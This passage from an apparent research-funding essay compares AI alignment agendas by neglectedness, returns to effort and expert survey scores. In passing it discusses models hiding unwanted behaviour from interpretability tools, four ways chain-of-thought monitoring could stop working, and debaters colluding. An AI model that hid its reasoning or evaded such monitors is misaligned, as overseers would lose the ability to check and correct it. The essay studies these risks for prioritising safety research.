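In *A Ricardian-Demand Explanation for Changing Pharmaceutical R&D Productivity*, Pauly and Myers (2016) offer another explanation for the fall. They argue that companies were responding to growing demand, much as farmers cultivate poorer land when grain prices rise, and they find that the extra spending since the late 1980s appears to have been profitable. Returns still diminish under this explanation, but the size of the fall depends partly on how much customers were willing to pay, so it is weaker evidence about how quickly good ideas run out.

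The single-problem argument fits small alignment agendas better. If an agenda has only five or six open questions, their difficulties can't be spread evenly over several orders of magnitude, and one reliable method for detecting deception might be worth more than everything else its researchers produce. Cotton-Barratt himself recommends the single-problem model when one discovery dominates. Heuristic explanations, which aims at one kind of formal account, is close to that case. Reverse engineering has over 100 people and many separate mechanisms to explain, so it is a better fit for the argument about fields.

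### How far tractability can vary

If returns are logarithmic, each agenda's tractability is constant, but it could still differ between agendas. There is an argument that it rarely differs by more than about a hundredfold.

1. Measure tractability as the expected share of a problem that one doubling of effort would solve, and take 10 per cent as typical.
2. A problem ten times less tractable would yield 1 per cent per doubling. Solving 10 per cent of it would take ten doublings, or about 1,000 times the present effort.
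3. With 1,000 times the effort, people could probably do much better than that on most problems that are solvable at all, even one as hard as founding a colony on Mars.
4. A problem ten times more tractable than the typical one would yield 100 per cent per doubling. Problems that easy are rarely still neglected.
5. Most problems under serious consideration therefore lie between 1 and 100 per cent per doubling.

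The box model gives the same result. A yield of 10 per cent per doubling corresponds to a box whose upper limit is about 1,000 times its lower limit. At 100 per cent, the upper limit is only twice the lower, so the funder almost knows the difficulty already. At 1 per cent, the box has to span 30 orders of magnitude, which nobody believes about a real research problem. An agenda with very low tractability is therefore more likely to be one that might be impossible, or that nobody yet knows how to begin. A thousandfold increase in the budget for teleportation, for example, might achieve nothing. For such a problem, the next researcher might do more good by working on a related theory that could eventually suggest an approach.

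Step 2 of the argument also assumes logarithmic returns. The reply is that the logarithmic curve is an ignorance prior, which describes what to believe when one knows nothing about a problem's structure, so someone who knows the structure should drop it. When COVID-19 emerged, nobody had spent anything on developing and distributing a vaccine. Going from $1 million to $2 million would have had almost no chance of solving the problem, because neither sum could pay for delivery to billions of people, while going from $100 billion to $200 billion would have had a good chance. Early spending can still be worth a lot if it attracts later spending, but in this case large sums were going to arrive anyway.

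Alignment researchers often know this kind of thing about their own projects. If they know that a convincing experiment costs $5 million in computing, a funder shouldn't assume that going from $1 million to $2 million will bring as much progress as going from $4 million to $8 million. A hundredfold range is also wider than most gaps in headcount between agendas, so it can't justify treating their tractability as equal.

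### The returns exponent

A funder who doubts the logarithmic curve can replace it with a family of curves, in which marginal value is proportional to effort *E* raised to a negative power:

$$\text{marginal value} \propto E^{-\eta}$$

The returns exponent η sets how fast marginal value falls. When η is 0, every person adds the same amount. When η is 0.5, progress grows with the square root of effort, so doubling progress takes four times the effort. When η is 1, progress grows with the logarithm of effort. When η is above 1, progress approaches a ceiling.

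If two agendas differ only in size, the smaller one's marginal value is higher by a factor of the ratio of the larger effort to the smaller, raised to the power η. The table shows this factor for a tenfold difference in effort and for the running example, using geometric means of the headcount ranges.

| Comparison | Ratio of effort | Advantage if η = 0.5 | If η = 1 | If η = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
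| Any two agendas a factor of ten apart | 10 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 |
| Chain-of-thought monitoring over reverse engineering | 4.5 | 2.1 | 4.5 | 9.5 |
| Emergent misalignment over reverse engineering, by headcount | 6.3 | 2.5 | 6.3 | 16 |
| Emergent misalignment over reverse engineering, by stock | 30 | 5.5 | 30 | 160 |
| Heuristic explanations over reverse engineering | 45 | 6.7 | 45 | 300 |

The exponent matters most where headcounts differ most. Depending on the exponent, heuristic explanations could be favored over reverse engineering by a factor of 7 or 300, with no change in how many people work on each.

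One way to estimate η is to ask how many projects are available at each level of quality. *Pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility*, an EA Forum post, assumes that a funder pays for the most cost-effective projects first and that cost-effectiveness follows a power law. Let *q* be the cost-effectiveness of the worst project funded so far. The total effort that projects at least this good can absorb is then proportional to *q* to the power −α, where α measures how quickly good projects become scarce as the bar rises. Turning the relation round gives

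$$E \propto q^{-\alpha} \quad\Rightarrow\quad q \propto E^{-1/\alpha}$$

so η = 1/α. In practice, a funder could ask researchers how much more work an agenda could absorb if the bar for funding were half as high. If the answer is twice as much in total, η is 1. If it is four times as much, η is 0.5, and if it is only 1.6 times as much, η is about 1.5.

According to the same post, Coefficient Giving used an η of 0.375 for GiveWell's spending in 2021, but treats returns to its own grantmaking as logarithmic by default. An η of 0.375 means that halving the bar makes room for more than six times as much funding. That's plausible for GiveWell, since a health programme can often expand to another district, but most alignment agendas have no equivalent way to expand.

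In the comments, Cotton-Barratt wrote that he still leaned towards his own model for the search for important breakthroughs, but that the power law might suit research funding opportunities. A funder who advertises for proposals can find plenty of mediocre ones, which lowers η. The post's author replied that Cotton-Barratt's spreadsheet example was itself a power law with η equal to 1, so they disagreed only about the exponent. Cotton-Barratt also suggested that if earlier donors have already taken the best opportunities, the best remaining ones may be about equally good, so a funder could spend quite a lot before marginal value fell much.

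The formula can't hold down to zero effort. With η at 1 or more, the first person to work on an untouched agenda would produce infinite value. The box model avoids this because nobody can succeed before *a*, the lowest plausible difficulty. When a count is as low as one or two people, the funder should ask what those people could finish instead of relying on an exponent. Effective Altruism Concepts' *Diminishing returns* points out that people and money can also have different curves. An agenda short of computing power may gain little from another researcher but a lot from another million dollars.

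### Evidence from economics and the history of science

Economists who study innovation often use an equation with two kinds of diminishing returns:

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = \theta A^{-\beta} I^{\lambda}$$

*A* is the level of a technology, *I* is current research effort and θ is a constant. The left side is the technology's growth rate. A positive β means that growth gets harder as the technology improves. If λ is below 1, people working at the same time get in each other's way, so doubling their number less than doubles the rate of progress. For a comparison by current headcount, the exponent is η = 1 − λ. β acts through the stock of past work.

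The best-known evidence on β comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* by Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017). They divided research spending by the wages of highly educated workers to get an effective number of researchers, then compared it with the growth rate of some measurable output. The density of computer chips doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2014, but sustaining that pace took 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in 1971. Other ways of adding up research across the industry give a factor of 8 to 26. Across the US economy, research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while growth per researcher has fallen 41-fold. Growth per researcher also fell in more than 85 per cent of the listed companies they studied.

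These figures depend on the unit of progress, so they don't prove that alignment research has steeply diminishing returns. If λ is 1, the equation implies that *A* grows in proportion to the stock of effort raised to the power 1/β. Returns are then exactly logarithmic if a constant percentage improvement in *A* counts as a constant amount of progress. For computer chips β is only 0.2, so density grew as the fifth power of the stock. Someone who counted transistors would conclude that each researcher was achieving far more than before.

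Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a comment on the paper, objects on these grounds. By then chips were around 32 million times as dense as in the early 1970s, so it is unsurprising that doubling their density again took more people. Bloom and colleagues concede that their unit is a convenient definition, and that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" might be a more accurate title. Progress on an alignment agenda, measured in percentage points of a problem solved, doesn't convert naturally into either unit. Their study is good evidence that progress in mature fields takes growing effort, but it can't be used to set η for interpretability.

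The result also depends on how effort is measured. In the same study, research productivity for cancer as a whole fell by 0.6 per cent a year when effort was measured by publications, and by 5.7 per cent a year when it was measured by clinical trials. For cotton, one definition of research effort gave a fall of 3.4 per cent a year and the other a rise of 1.3 per cent. A funder choosing between narrow and broad counts of an alignment agenda faces the same difficulty with much less data.

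Statistical problems make λ even harder to estimate. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) reanalysed the US data and got a λ of 1.33 with a standard error of 0.82, so it couldn't rule out a λ of zero, which would mean that the number of researchers had no effect on growth. The estimate was this imprecise because research effort and productivity had both risen fairly steadily since 1948, with a correlation of 0.974. As a result, 67 years of data contained about as much information for separating β from λ as three independent observations.

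Their second case is closer in size to an alignment agenda. Stockfish is an open-source chess program whose contributors have tested proposed changes on a shared platform since 2013. Erdil and colleagues measured effort by the number of tests completed per day, and progress by how much less computation the program needed to play at a given strength. They estimated λ at 0.39, with a standard error of 0.08, and β at 0.48. Doubling the number of tests would therefore raise the rate of progress by about 31 per cent. This implies an η of 0.61 for current effort. At that value, an agenda a tenth the size of another has a fourfold advantage.

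I'd be wary of applying even that figure directly if "effort" means people, because the Stockfish estimate counts tests, and one researcher can run many of them.

Stockfish also has an objective score for every change, which no alignment agenda has. Contributors may run more tests when they expect progress, so the estimate may partly reflect their optimism.

Other estimates of duplication don't settle the value of λ. Bloom and colleagues assume that λ is 1, check their results with 0.75, and note that economists have no agreed value. Erdil and colleagues cite a 2020 meta-analysis by Sequeira and Neves that found fairly strong diminishing returns to adding researchers. Bloom and colleagues expect duplication to be worse when a field doubles within a year than when it grows gradually. This matters for alignment because a single large grant can double an agenda's headcount in months.

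None of these studies isolates the effect of funding. Fields attract money when they look promising, so effort and progress can rise together even if the extra money does little. Coefficient Giving's model of the social returns to research doesn't solve this problem, because it starts from the world's $2 trillion of annual research spending and estimates average returns. Comparing groups that narrowly won a grant with similar groups that narrowly missed one would be more informative. But this would show only what a grant achieved at one level of funding, and a funder would need such results at several levels to draw a curve.

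Wagner-Döbler (2001), in *Rescher's Principle of Decreasing Marginal Returns of Scientific Research*, tested a logarithmic law against publication data from mathematics and physics in the 19th century, when both fields were smaller. The law held except in the disciplines' early phases, where a square-root law seemed to fit better. If total output is proportional to effort, a square-root law corresponds to an η of 0.5. The relation between manpower and first-rate contributors also fluctuated considerably, so a small field observed for only a few years could easily depart from either curve.

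For the running example, an η of 1 is a reasonable starting point for reverse engineering, the largest and oldest of the four agendas, if the funder uses the stock of effort. The case for 0.5 is stronger when one of the agendas is young, because both the early-phase data and the Stockfish estimate suggest a slower decline than the logarithmic curve. Returns may even increase at first. Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity in two categories of cancer research rose between 1975 and the mid-1980s before it fell. A funder comparing heuristic explanations with reverse engineering should therefore try 0.5 as well as 1. Using 0.5 cuts the smaller agenda's advantage from 45 times to about 7.

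## When more people make the next person more useful

With logarithmic returns, or any returns exponent above zero, each person who joins an agenda adds less than the one before, but in a very small agenda each may add more. A researcher working alone has to build tools, find out which questions are worth asking and persuade funders to recognise the subject before getting a result. The tenth researcher can skip most of that. Where returns increase like this, a very low headcount is a point against the agenda.

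### Where increasing returns come from

*A cause can be too neglected* (saulius, 2020) argues that a new organisation working on baitfish or another obscure animal-welfare problem would be staffed by beginners with no mentors. They would have to build up the knowledge from scratch, and donors would never have heard of the problem. Saulius had at first seen it as an advantage that almost nobody worked on these problems. In a podcast interview quoted beneath the post, William MacAskill said that if nobody had ever discussed the risks of AI, people who suddenly became worried about them would have no idea what to do, and returns would rise while they found out.

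That argument applies better to AI safety as a whole than to one agenda within it. A new agenda already has access to the field's funders and fellowships, and because many researchers work on several agendas, a newcomer can often find a mentor in a related one.

Shared tools and benchmarks are another source of increasing returns. Suppose a benchmark takes two person-years to build and saves each researcher a month a year. It would take three researchers eight years to save as much time as went into building it, and 24 researchers one year. Once it exists, each new user saves a month a year, however many others use it. The work of building it therefore makes a small agenda a poor choice only until someone has done it. After that, returns keep rising only if new users also improve the tool for existing ones, for example by adding tests or results to compare against.

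Some work also needs a team of a minimum size. Kenna and Berche (2010), in *Critical mass and the dependency of research quality on group size*, used scores from the UK's 2008 assessment of university research. In most disciplines, quality rose with group size up to a breakpoint, then levelled off or rose more slowly. They explain this by the number of pairs of colleagues who can work together, which is *N*(*N* − 1)/2 in a group of *N* people. If each person adds 1 unit and each pair adds 0.2 (invented figures), 30 people produce 36 units in ten groups of three and 57 in three groups of ten.

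Kenna and Berche put the critical mass at half the breakpoint. A new researcher adds less than they would in a large group if the group is below critical mass, and more if it is between critical mass and the breakpoint. The estimated critical mass is 2 or fewer for pure mathematics, about 6 for applied mathematics and 13 for physics. For computer science, three breakpoints fitted about equally well, giving critical masses of 5.6, 16.3 and 24.6. If work on heuristic explanations resembles pure mathematics, three people may be enough to exceed critical mass.

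This evidence is open to dispute. *Academic research groups* (2015), which returns to the same theory, acknowledges that several analyses of citation counts found no sign of a critical mass. Good groups also attract more people, which could explain why larger groups do better, although Kenna and Berche argue that this can't be the main explanation because quality would then rise with size without a break. They also studied groups rather than agendas, and an agenda's headcount doesn't show whether its 30 people work in three teams or ten.

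Returns look close to constant at the scale of whole subfields. Dong, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Allometric Scaling in Scientific Fields*, found that the number of papers grows as the number of authors raised to the power 1.010 in economics, 1.036 in physics and 1.074 in mathematics. At 1.074, a subfield ten times larger publishes about 19 per cent more papers per author. But when they counted an author again for every paper, all the exponents fell below 1, so the direction of the effect depends on how effort is measured. Papers are also a crude measure of progress. One physics subfield in the data had 4,537 authors, so the results may not hold for an agenda with three researchers.

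Finally, some work has no value until it is complete. The essay *Against neglectedness* gives vaccines as an example, and also safe AI design if any small error would still lead to disaster. It argues that every hour of such work is worth the same, because somebody has to do the hard parts as well as the easy ones. That holds if someone is sure to finish. If a problem needs 100 person-years and work will stop at 90, one more person-year is worth nothing by itself, but the last ten together are worth the whole solution.

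### An S-shaped curve

A simple curve with increasing returns at first and diminishing returns later is

$$\text{progress} = \frac{x^2}{x^2 + 30^2}$$

where *x* is the number of FTEs and progress is the share of the problem solved. Thirty people solve half of it. The slope gives the marginal value of a person:

$$\frac{1800\,x}{(x^2 + 900)^2}$$

The share of the problem that one more person solves peaks at 30/√3, or about 17 FTEs, where it is about 2.2 percentage points. At 3 FTEs it is 0.65 points, less than a third as much. Dividing by headcount reverses this ranking and makes the three-person agenda look 5.7 times better. In terms of the three ratios, the smaller agenda's neglectedness is 5.7 times higher, but its tractability is 19 times lower.

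If all four agendas in the running example followed this curve and had equally important problems, the results would be as follows.

| Agenda | FTEs | Increase in effort from one more person | Points solved by one more person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heuristic explanations | 3 | 33% | 0.65 |
| Emergent misalignment | 22 | 4.5% | 2.07 |
| Chain-of-thought monitoring | 32 | 3.1% | 1.56 |
| Reverse engineering | 141 | 0.7% | 0.06 |

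The heuristic explanations agenda drops from first to third, while the order of the other three stays the same. A threshold of this size weakens the case for the smallest agenda without helping the largest. Nobody has measured such a curve for any of the four, and the result depends heavily on the choice of 30.

The size of the grant matters as well. In the comments on saulius's post, MichaelStJules suggested measuring neglectedness for an investment of a given size instead of for one extra person or dollar. On this curve, a single hire does far more good in the 17-person agenda. With 20 hires, each agenda gains 36 points. With 24, the three-person agenda gains 44 points and the 17-person agenda gains 41, assuming that 24 people can join three without getting in each other's way. So a donor who can pay for one researcher may be right to choose a different agenda from one who can pay for a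 whole team.

### Testing the critics' case

Oesterheld (2017), in *Complications in evaluating neglectedness*, points out that returns curves differ in scale and shape, so effort to date doesn't translate directly into the value of the next dollar. Sixty people are well past the peak of the curve above. If the halfway point were 300 people instead of 30, the peak would be at 173, and sixty would still be on the rising part.

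Oesterheld also expects many areas to start with increasing returns, because the first $10,000 probably goes on organising, on setting priorities, and on projects that later turn out to be poor choices. For an alignment agenda, $10,000 might pay for about a month of one researcher's time. A set-up cost that small would hardly affect a grant, so the argument matters for alignment agendas only if their set-up costs are much larger.

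A research area could have increasing returns for a long time. *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact* contrasts research with competitive markets, where a firm with increasing returns can expand, cut its prices and take customers from its rivals. By the time the market settles, firms have usually reached constant or diminishing returns. A research institute with increasing returns would have to convince donors that its next million will do more good than its last, and donors may not notice or respond. This is plausible for agendas that depend on many small donors, but less so where one large funder could pay for the whole expansion.

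80,000 Hours replies that increasing returns are more likely within organisations than within problem areas. Three people working on an alignment agenda in a big AI company can use its computing clusters and recruiters from the first day, whereas three people starting a non-profit have to arrange these themselves. 80,000 Hours also doubts that returns increase even at very small scales, because the first work on a problem shows whether more would be worthwhile. Three people who spend a year finding out that an agenda is hopeless may save the next funder millions, even though they have solved none of the problem. saulius agrees that this value of information can outweigh the set-up costs.

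For his part, Cotton-Barratt, in *Areas of endeavour*, accepts that the logarithmic approximation can break down at the beginning or end of a field.

In *Effective Altruism and Systemic Change*, the philosopher Antonin Broi takes the criticism further, arguing that people who always take the best marginal opportunity could miss projects that do good only once funding passes a threshold. He imagines two donors, Alice and Bob. If both fund an ordinary project, they achieve 1 unit of good, and if only one does, 0.6. A more ambitious project achieves 2 units, but only if both fund it. If both are funding the ordinary project and Alice alone switches, the total falls from 1 to 0.6, so anyone evaluating one donation at a time would advise her against switching. They can do better only if they agree to switch together or one of them saves enough to fund the ambitious project alone.

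Broi claims only that the usual method would overlook such projects, not that they exist. He also admits that a threshold in actual returns needn't produce increasing *expected* returns, since donors seldom know where the threshold lies. If each extra unit of effort is less likely than the last to cross the threshold, expected returns diminish. Cotton-Barratt's model of a single problem of unknown difficulty works this way.

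The S-curve shows how much uncertainty this takes. The table below averages the marginal value over several equally likely halfway points.

| Possible halfway points (FTEs) | Points per extra person at 3 FTEs | At 17 FTEs | Better buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.65 | 2.2 | 17-person agenda, by 3.3 times |
| 10, 30, 100 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 3-person agenda, by 1.2 times |
| 3, 10, 30, 100, 300 | 4.5 | 1.0 | 3-person agenda, by 4.4 times |

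With the widest range of halfway points, the smaller agenda's advantage is close to the 5.7 times that logarithmic returns would give. Most of this advantage comes from the chance that the halfway point is as low as 3, which would mean the three people on the smaller agenda had already solved half the problem. If they plainly haven't, the funder should drop that possibility. The advantage then shrinks or disappears, and the 1/*x* formula overstates it.

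### Agendas that depend on each other

Comparing agendas one at a time also assumes that work on one doesn't change the returns to the others. Broi questions this too, discussing the possibility that charities providing a service draw away the people who would otherwise have pressed the state to provide it, making political reform harder.

Two agendas are complements if progress on one makes work on the other more valuable. Suppose one agenda develops a way to detect a fault in a model and another a way to repair it, and neither is any use alone. Let *x* and *y* be their headcounts, and let progress in percentage points be

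$$\frac{x \times y}{100}$$

If five people work on detection and 40 on repair, one more person on detection adds 0.4 points. If only four people work on repair, the same hire adds 0.04. Detection has five people in both cases, so a formula that uses only that number gives the same estimate for both.

Valuing each agenda separately also undervalues a joint grant. If one agenda has five people and the other has 40, doubling the number of people on either one adds 2 points of progress. Adding those two gains gives 4 points, but doubling both raises progress from 2 points to 8, a gain of 6.

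Agendas are substitutes if success with one leaves less for the other to do. Let *p* and *q* be the chances that two methods work, independently of each other. If either method is enough, they are substitutes. The chance of success is then 1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*), and raising *p* by one percentage point adds 1 − *q* points. If both methods are necessary, they are complements. The chance is then *pq*, and the same improvement adds *q* points. When *q* rises from 0.1 to 0.8, work on the first method becomes eight times as valuable if the two are complements, and loses more than three quarters of its value if they are substitutes.

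In alignment, how much a second technique adds often depends on whether it fails in the same conditions as the first. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, consider ten safety techniques that each fail 10 per cent of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases. If the techniques always fail together, the risk stays at 10 per cent, and nine of the ten add nothing.

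Dung and Mai compare seven alignment techniques against seven general ways of failing. Learning from human feedback, learning from AI feedback, and using a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model all fit easily into present training methods. They judge all three vulnerable to very large or sudden jumps in capability, early deception by the model, emergent misalignment, tasks that are as hard to check as to perform, and dangerous generalisation from alignment training. On this analysis, an agenda devoted to a fourth technique with the same weaknesses would have little marginal value, however few people worked on it.

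Two other techniques, debate and representation engineering, have different weaknesses. In debate, AI systems argue opposing sides of a question before a human judge. In representation engineering, researchers find and alter patterns in a network's internal activity that correspond to concepts such as honesty. A deceptive model could evade representation engineering, but debate might expose it. Collusion between debaters is a weakness only of debate, while both techniques are vulnerable to dangerous generalisation.

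For estimating marginal value, the two techniques are substitutes, although Dung and Mai call them complementary. A technique that works 90 per cent of the time adds 90 percentage points of safety if it is the only one. Added to an equally reliable technique, it contributes 9 points if their failures are independent and none if their failures are identical. Even if it works whenever the other fails, it adds only 10. Research on fitting debate into standard training, which Dung and Mai recommend, does complement research on debate itself, because neither is worth much if the other fails.

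The running example contains both relationships. Dung and Mai cite evidence that emergent misalignment comes from internal features linked to "evil" personas, and think representation engineering could probably guard against it. Research that identifies such features gives interpretability tools a target, and better tools make the features easier to find. Chain-of-thought monitoring is a partial substitute for other ways of catching misbehaviour, since monitoring a network's internal activity may catch what a chain-of-thought monitor misses. If all these methods were perfect substitutes, only their combined 240 FTEs would matter, and the 32 on chain-of-thought monitoring would be no more neglected than the rest.

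Dung and Mai describe their judgements as exploratory. A funder can use them to decide which agendas to assess together, but not as numbers in a formula.

### How to tell which regime an agenda is in

An assessor can start by asking what the next hire would do for the first six months. Feng, in an EA Forum essay on neglectedness, expects diminishing returns where the benefits of each piece of work are modular, additive and independent, as with malaria bed nets. If the new hire could run a separate experiment with existing tools, their work fits that description. Feng associates increasing returns with large up-front costs, learning from experience and network effects, where each new user makes earlier investments more valuable. If the new hire would mostly be building infrastructure, or waiting for someone else to build it, the agenda probably still has increasing returns.

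The amount already spent on a field isn't enough to tell whether the next contribution will be more or less useful. Feng gives the example of solar power, which attracts huge investment but supplies only about 7 per cent of the world's electricity, and further deployment still lowers its costs.

Knowing how close the agenda is to a threshold also helps. If its researchers can list the missing parts and estimate how many people each one needs, the assessor can use those estimates instead of a curve and fund either the whole list or none of it. If their estimates range from three people to three hundred, it is better to assume diminishing expected returns. Team size also matters, since several groups of two or three might gain more from merging than from another hire.

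For an agenda with a few years of history, publication counts offer a rough check on whether returns are increasing. Bettencourt, Kaiser and colleagues, in *Population modeling of the emergence and development of scientific fields*, found that the number of new papers in a field scales as a power of the number of new authors. An exponent above 1 suggests increasing returns, and one below 1 suggests decreasing returns. If an agenda's new authors double from 10 to 20 a year and its new papers rise from 12 to 30, the exponent is ln 2.5 / ln 2, or about 1.3. If papers rise only to 20, it is about 0.7. A fashionable topic can produce a high exponent without much progress, so the assessor should also read some of the papers.

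The assessor can detect dependence between agendas by asking researchers what they would do if a neighbouring agenda succeeded tomorrow. If they would have more to work with, the two agendas are complements, and the funder should estimate the value of a joint grant. If they would move to another problem, the agendas are substitutes, and the effort count for either should include most of the people working on the other.

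## Adding importance and tractability, and doing the sum

A funder can calculate neglectedness, one of the three ratios in a marginal value, from the effort count. The other two, importance and tractability, require judgement. Importance takes more care to estimate for an agenda than for a problem, because an agenda is one approach among several and may leave most of the problem unsolved however much money it receives.

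### What an agenda could achieve with unlimited effort

An agenda's importance is the product of the value of solving the whole problem, the share of the problem the agenda could solve with unlimited effort (its ceiling), and the chance that its premises hold. Suppose that preventing harm from misaligned AI agents is worth 1,000 units of good, and that chain-of-thought monitoring could at best prevent 40 per cent of the harm. If there is a 50 per cent chance that future models will still write out their reasoning legibly, the agenda's importance is 1,000 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 200 units. All three inputs are invented, but a funder who leaves out the ceiling and the chance that the premises hold is in effect setting both to one.

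The premises are sometimes quite specific. *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety* (Korbak, 2025) gives two reasons why monitoring works at present. Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, have to write out their reasoning on hard tasks, and models are bad at leaving information out even when told to. The paper also lists four threats. The reasoning could drift away from legible English, developers could train on it directly, other training could distort it indirectly, or models could start to reason internally instead of in text. If each threat has a 20 per cent chance of making monitoring useless, and they are independent, the chance of escaping all four is 0.8⁴, or 41 per cent. They probably aren't independent, since a developer who wants to keep the reasoning readable would guard against several at once, so the true figure should be somewhat higher.

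Reverse engineering rests on its own contested premise, that a deceptive model can't hide from the tools. CaML's *What is the alignment community thinking*, a set of polls by a group that wants to build compassion into AI systems, found that 84 per cent of voters on an open forum expected deceptive AIs to be able to hide unwanted behaviour from them. A panel of 14 researchers was nearly neutral, averaging +0.4 on a scale from −5 to +5, with a standard deviation of 2.6. One panellist thought hiding would be a problem only under strong training pressure. Even if the forum majority is right, the agenda still has some importance, because the tools could find faults in models that aren't trying to hide anything.

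Some ceilings apply to alignment research as a whole. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, argues that even perfectly aligned systems could cause severe harm through competition, feedback loops and the way institutions respond to them, but does not estimate how much harm would remain. This argument matters a good deal to someone choosing between alignment and AI governance. However, a ceiling that lowers the importance scores of all four agendas by the same proportion does not affect the comparison among them.

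Großmann also collects results from computer science showing that no general procedure can certify a sufficiently expressive system as aligned on every input. These results limit agendas that aim for guarantees, but they matter less for the heuristic explanations agenda, which uses estimates because proofs are out of reach.

Ceilings also limit how a funder can use the rule of thumb that one doubling of effort solves between 1 and 100 per cent of a problem. The rule suits a whole problem, which people can attack from any direction, but a single approach may stop making progress early. If an agenda can solve at most 5 per cent of the problem, the typical figure of 10 per cent per doubling is twice what the agenda could ever achieve. If the funder instead applies the 10 per cent to the part the agenda can solve, one doubling solves 0.5 per cent of the whole problem.

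To estimate tractability for that part, a funder can ask researchers how much effort would finish the work. If 80 per cent of what the agenda could do remains undone, and they think finishing it would take 256 times the effort so far, effort would have to double eight times, and each doubling would complete an average of 10 per cent of the total. The researchers should assume that the premises hold when they answer, because the importance estimate already includes the chance that they don't.

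### The cause-stuffing pump

A funder can count every researcher correctly and still get an inflated score by widening the definition of the problem and then applying the rule of thumb about tractability (the "cause-stuffing pump").

The 20-person agenda from the first worked example has a marginal value of 2.5 units per person. An advocate could redefine its goal to include neighbouring problems that nobody works on or knows how to solve, making the goal worth 1,000 times as much while the headcount stays at 20. The advocate might admit that the wider problem must be less tractable, but say that tractability rarely differs by more than a factor of 100, and divide by 100. The estimated marginal value would then be ten times higher, although the next hire would do the same work as before.

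| | Narrow problem | Wide problem, rule of thumb | Wide problem, same work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance (units per point) | 10 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Tractability (points per 1% more effort) | 0.05 | 0.0005 | 0.00005 |
| Neglectedness (% more effort per person) | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Marginal value (units per person) | 2.5 | 25 | 2.5 |

The last column has the right answer. The next hire solves as much as before, but that amount is now a thousand times smaller as a share of the problem, so tractability has to fall a thousandfold. The rule of thumb doesn't allow for such a large drop because it covers only problems that people could plausibly solve.

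Broadening a goal can make work seem more valuable than it is, but this is easy to spot when the problem is concrete. If a campaign to vaccinate 100 people adds 100,000 more in a war zone to its goal but has no way to reach them, its next dollar is clearly no more valuable than before. The error is easier to make with alignment agendas because people naturally describe their success in broad terms. A supporter of heuristic explanations could say that the agenda aims to estimate what a network will do on untested inputs, or that it aims to prevent catastrophic behaviour by superintelligent AI. Both descriptions can be sincere, but the second includes many problems that no current researcher on the agenda knows how to approach.

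A broad definition is sometimes right, for instance when one tool would help with several problems. To check, the funder can write down what the next hire would do under each definition. If the work and its likely results are the same, the marginal value is the same. If the broad definition adds a new project, the funder can assess that project separately.

### What expert surveys can supply

The most detailed survey of research priorities so far is *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025), run by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. It invited 515 researchers to rate 105 areas of AI reliability and security research, and 53 researchers, about one in ten, rated at least one area between December 2024 and March 2025. Respondents rated importance by how strongly they agreed that resolving an area's core challenges would significantly reduce the risk of severe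 harm, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. They rated tractability by how strongly they agreed that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. Both scales ran from 1 to 5, and the survey ranked areas by the product of their two average scores.

Forecasting which abilities emerge as models grow came first, with 21.25 out of 25. Next came evaluations of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers, and evaluations of deception and scheming. The lowest scores went to the theory of how deep learning works, with 4.67 for the study of how training algorithms reach a solution. O'Brien and colleagues left out 29 areas that had two or fewer ratings on either question, but some of the remaining areas had only slightly more. For example, the top area's importance score of 5 out of 5 came from three people.

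None of the survey's areas coincides with an agenda in the running example. The nearest matches are as follows.

| Agenda | Nearest area in the survey | Importance | Tractability | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse engineering | Feature and circuit analysis | 3.43 | 3.17 | 10.9 |
| Chain-of-thought monitoring | Oversight and monitoring of AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.7 |
| Emergent misalignment | Simplified models built to show misalignment | 4.07 | 3.86 | 15.7 |
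| Heuristic explanations | Formal verification of AI systems | 3.82 | 3.09 | 11.8 |

Matching an agenda to a different area can change its score. Validating and applying interpretability methods scored 17.5, well above feature and circuit analysis. The former is closer to pragmatic interpretability, which *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* describes as using lightweight tools on concrete safety problems instead of pursuing complete reverse engineering. A funder who looked up "interpretability" could find either score.

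Respondents agreed about some areas far more than others. Nine people rated the monitoring of AI agents, with a standard deviation of about 0.7 for both importance and tractability. Feature and circuit analysis had the second-widest disagreement in the survey, with standard deviations of 1.7 for importance and 1.5 for tractability among six or seven people. With that much disagreement, a funder would learn more from hearing the two sides than from using the average of 3.43.

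Respondents also chose which fields to rate, and most of the people invited had written papers in the listed areas. They may have favoured their own work, but the researchers couldn't check this because responses were anonymous. The survey closed just as the first work on emergent misalignment appeared, so its score for the nearest area is only a rough guide to that agenda.

The survey's importance question is about total value. Its tractability question is about what an extra $10 million would achieve, whereas tractability in the three ratios is about the effect of a percentage increase in effort. A respondent who takes the survey question literally has to consider how much the area already receives, since $10 million is a smaller percentage increase for a crowded area. The answer therefore combines tractability with neglectedness, and a funder who divided it by headcount would count crowding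 twice.

In the running example, that mistake changes the order. Compared by their products alone, monitoring scores 1.8 times as high as reverse engineering, and emergent misalignment scores 1.4 times as high. Dividing by headcount gives 8.1 for monitoring and 9.1 for emergent misalignment, which puts emergent misalignment ahead of monitoring.

Even used correctly, the products don't measure how many times better one agenda is than another. The highest score in the survey is less than five times the lowest. A respondent who thought $10 million would do a lot and one who thought it would do a hundred times more than that could both only tick "strongly agree". The scores are reasonable evidence of how the agendas rank, but a score of 20 doesn't mean twice the value of a score of 10.

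Newer surveys ask more directly about the margin but compare broader options. In February 2026, the *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* asked people attending a summit on existential risk where the field should direct more or fewer resources "on the current margin". The 59 who agreed to share their answers leaned slightly towards fewer resources for misaligned AI takeover (−0.14 on a scale from −2 to +2) and more strongly towards extra resources for preventing people from using AI to seize power (+0.78). When asked to pick up to three fields that most needed significantly more resources, 15 per cent chose technical safety research, which ranked tenth of 14.

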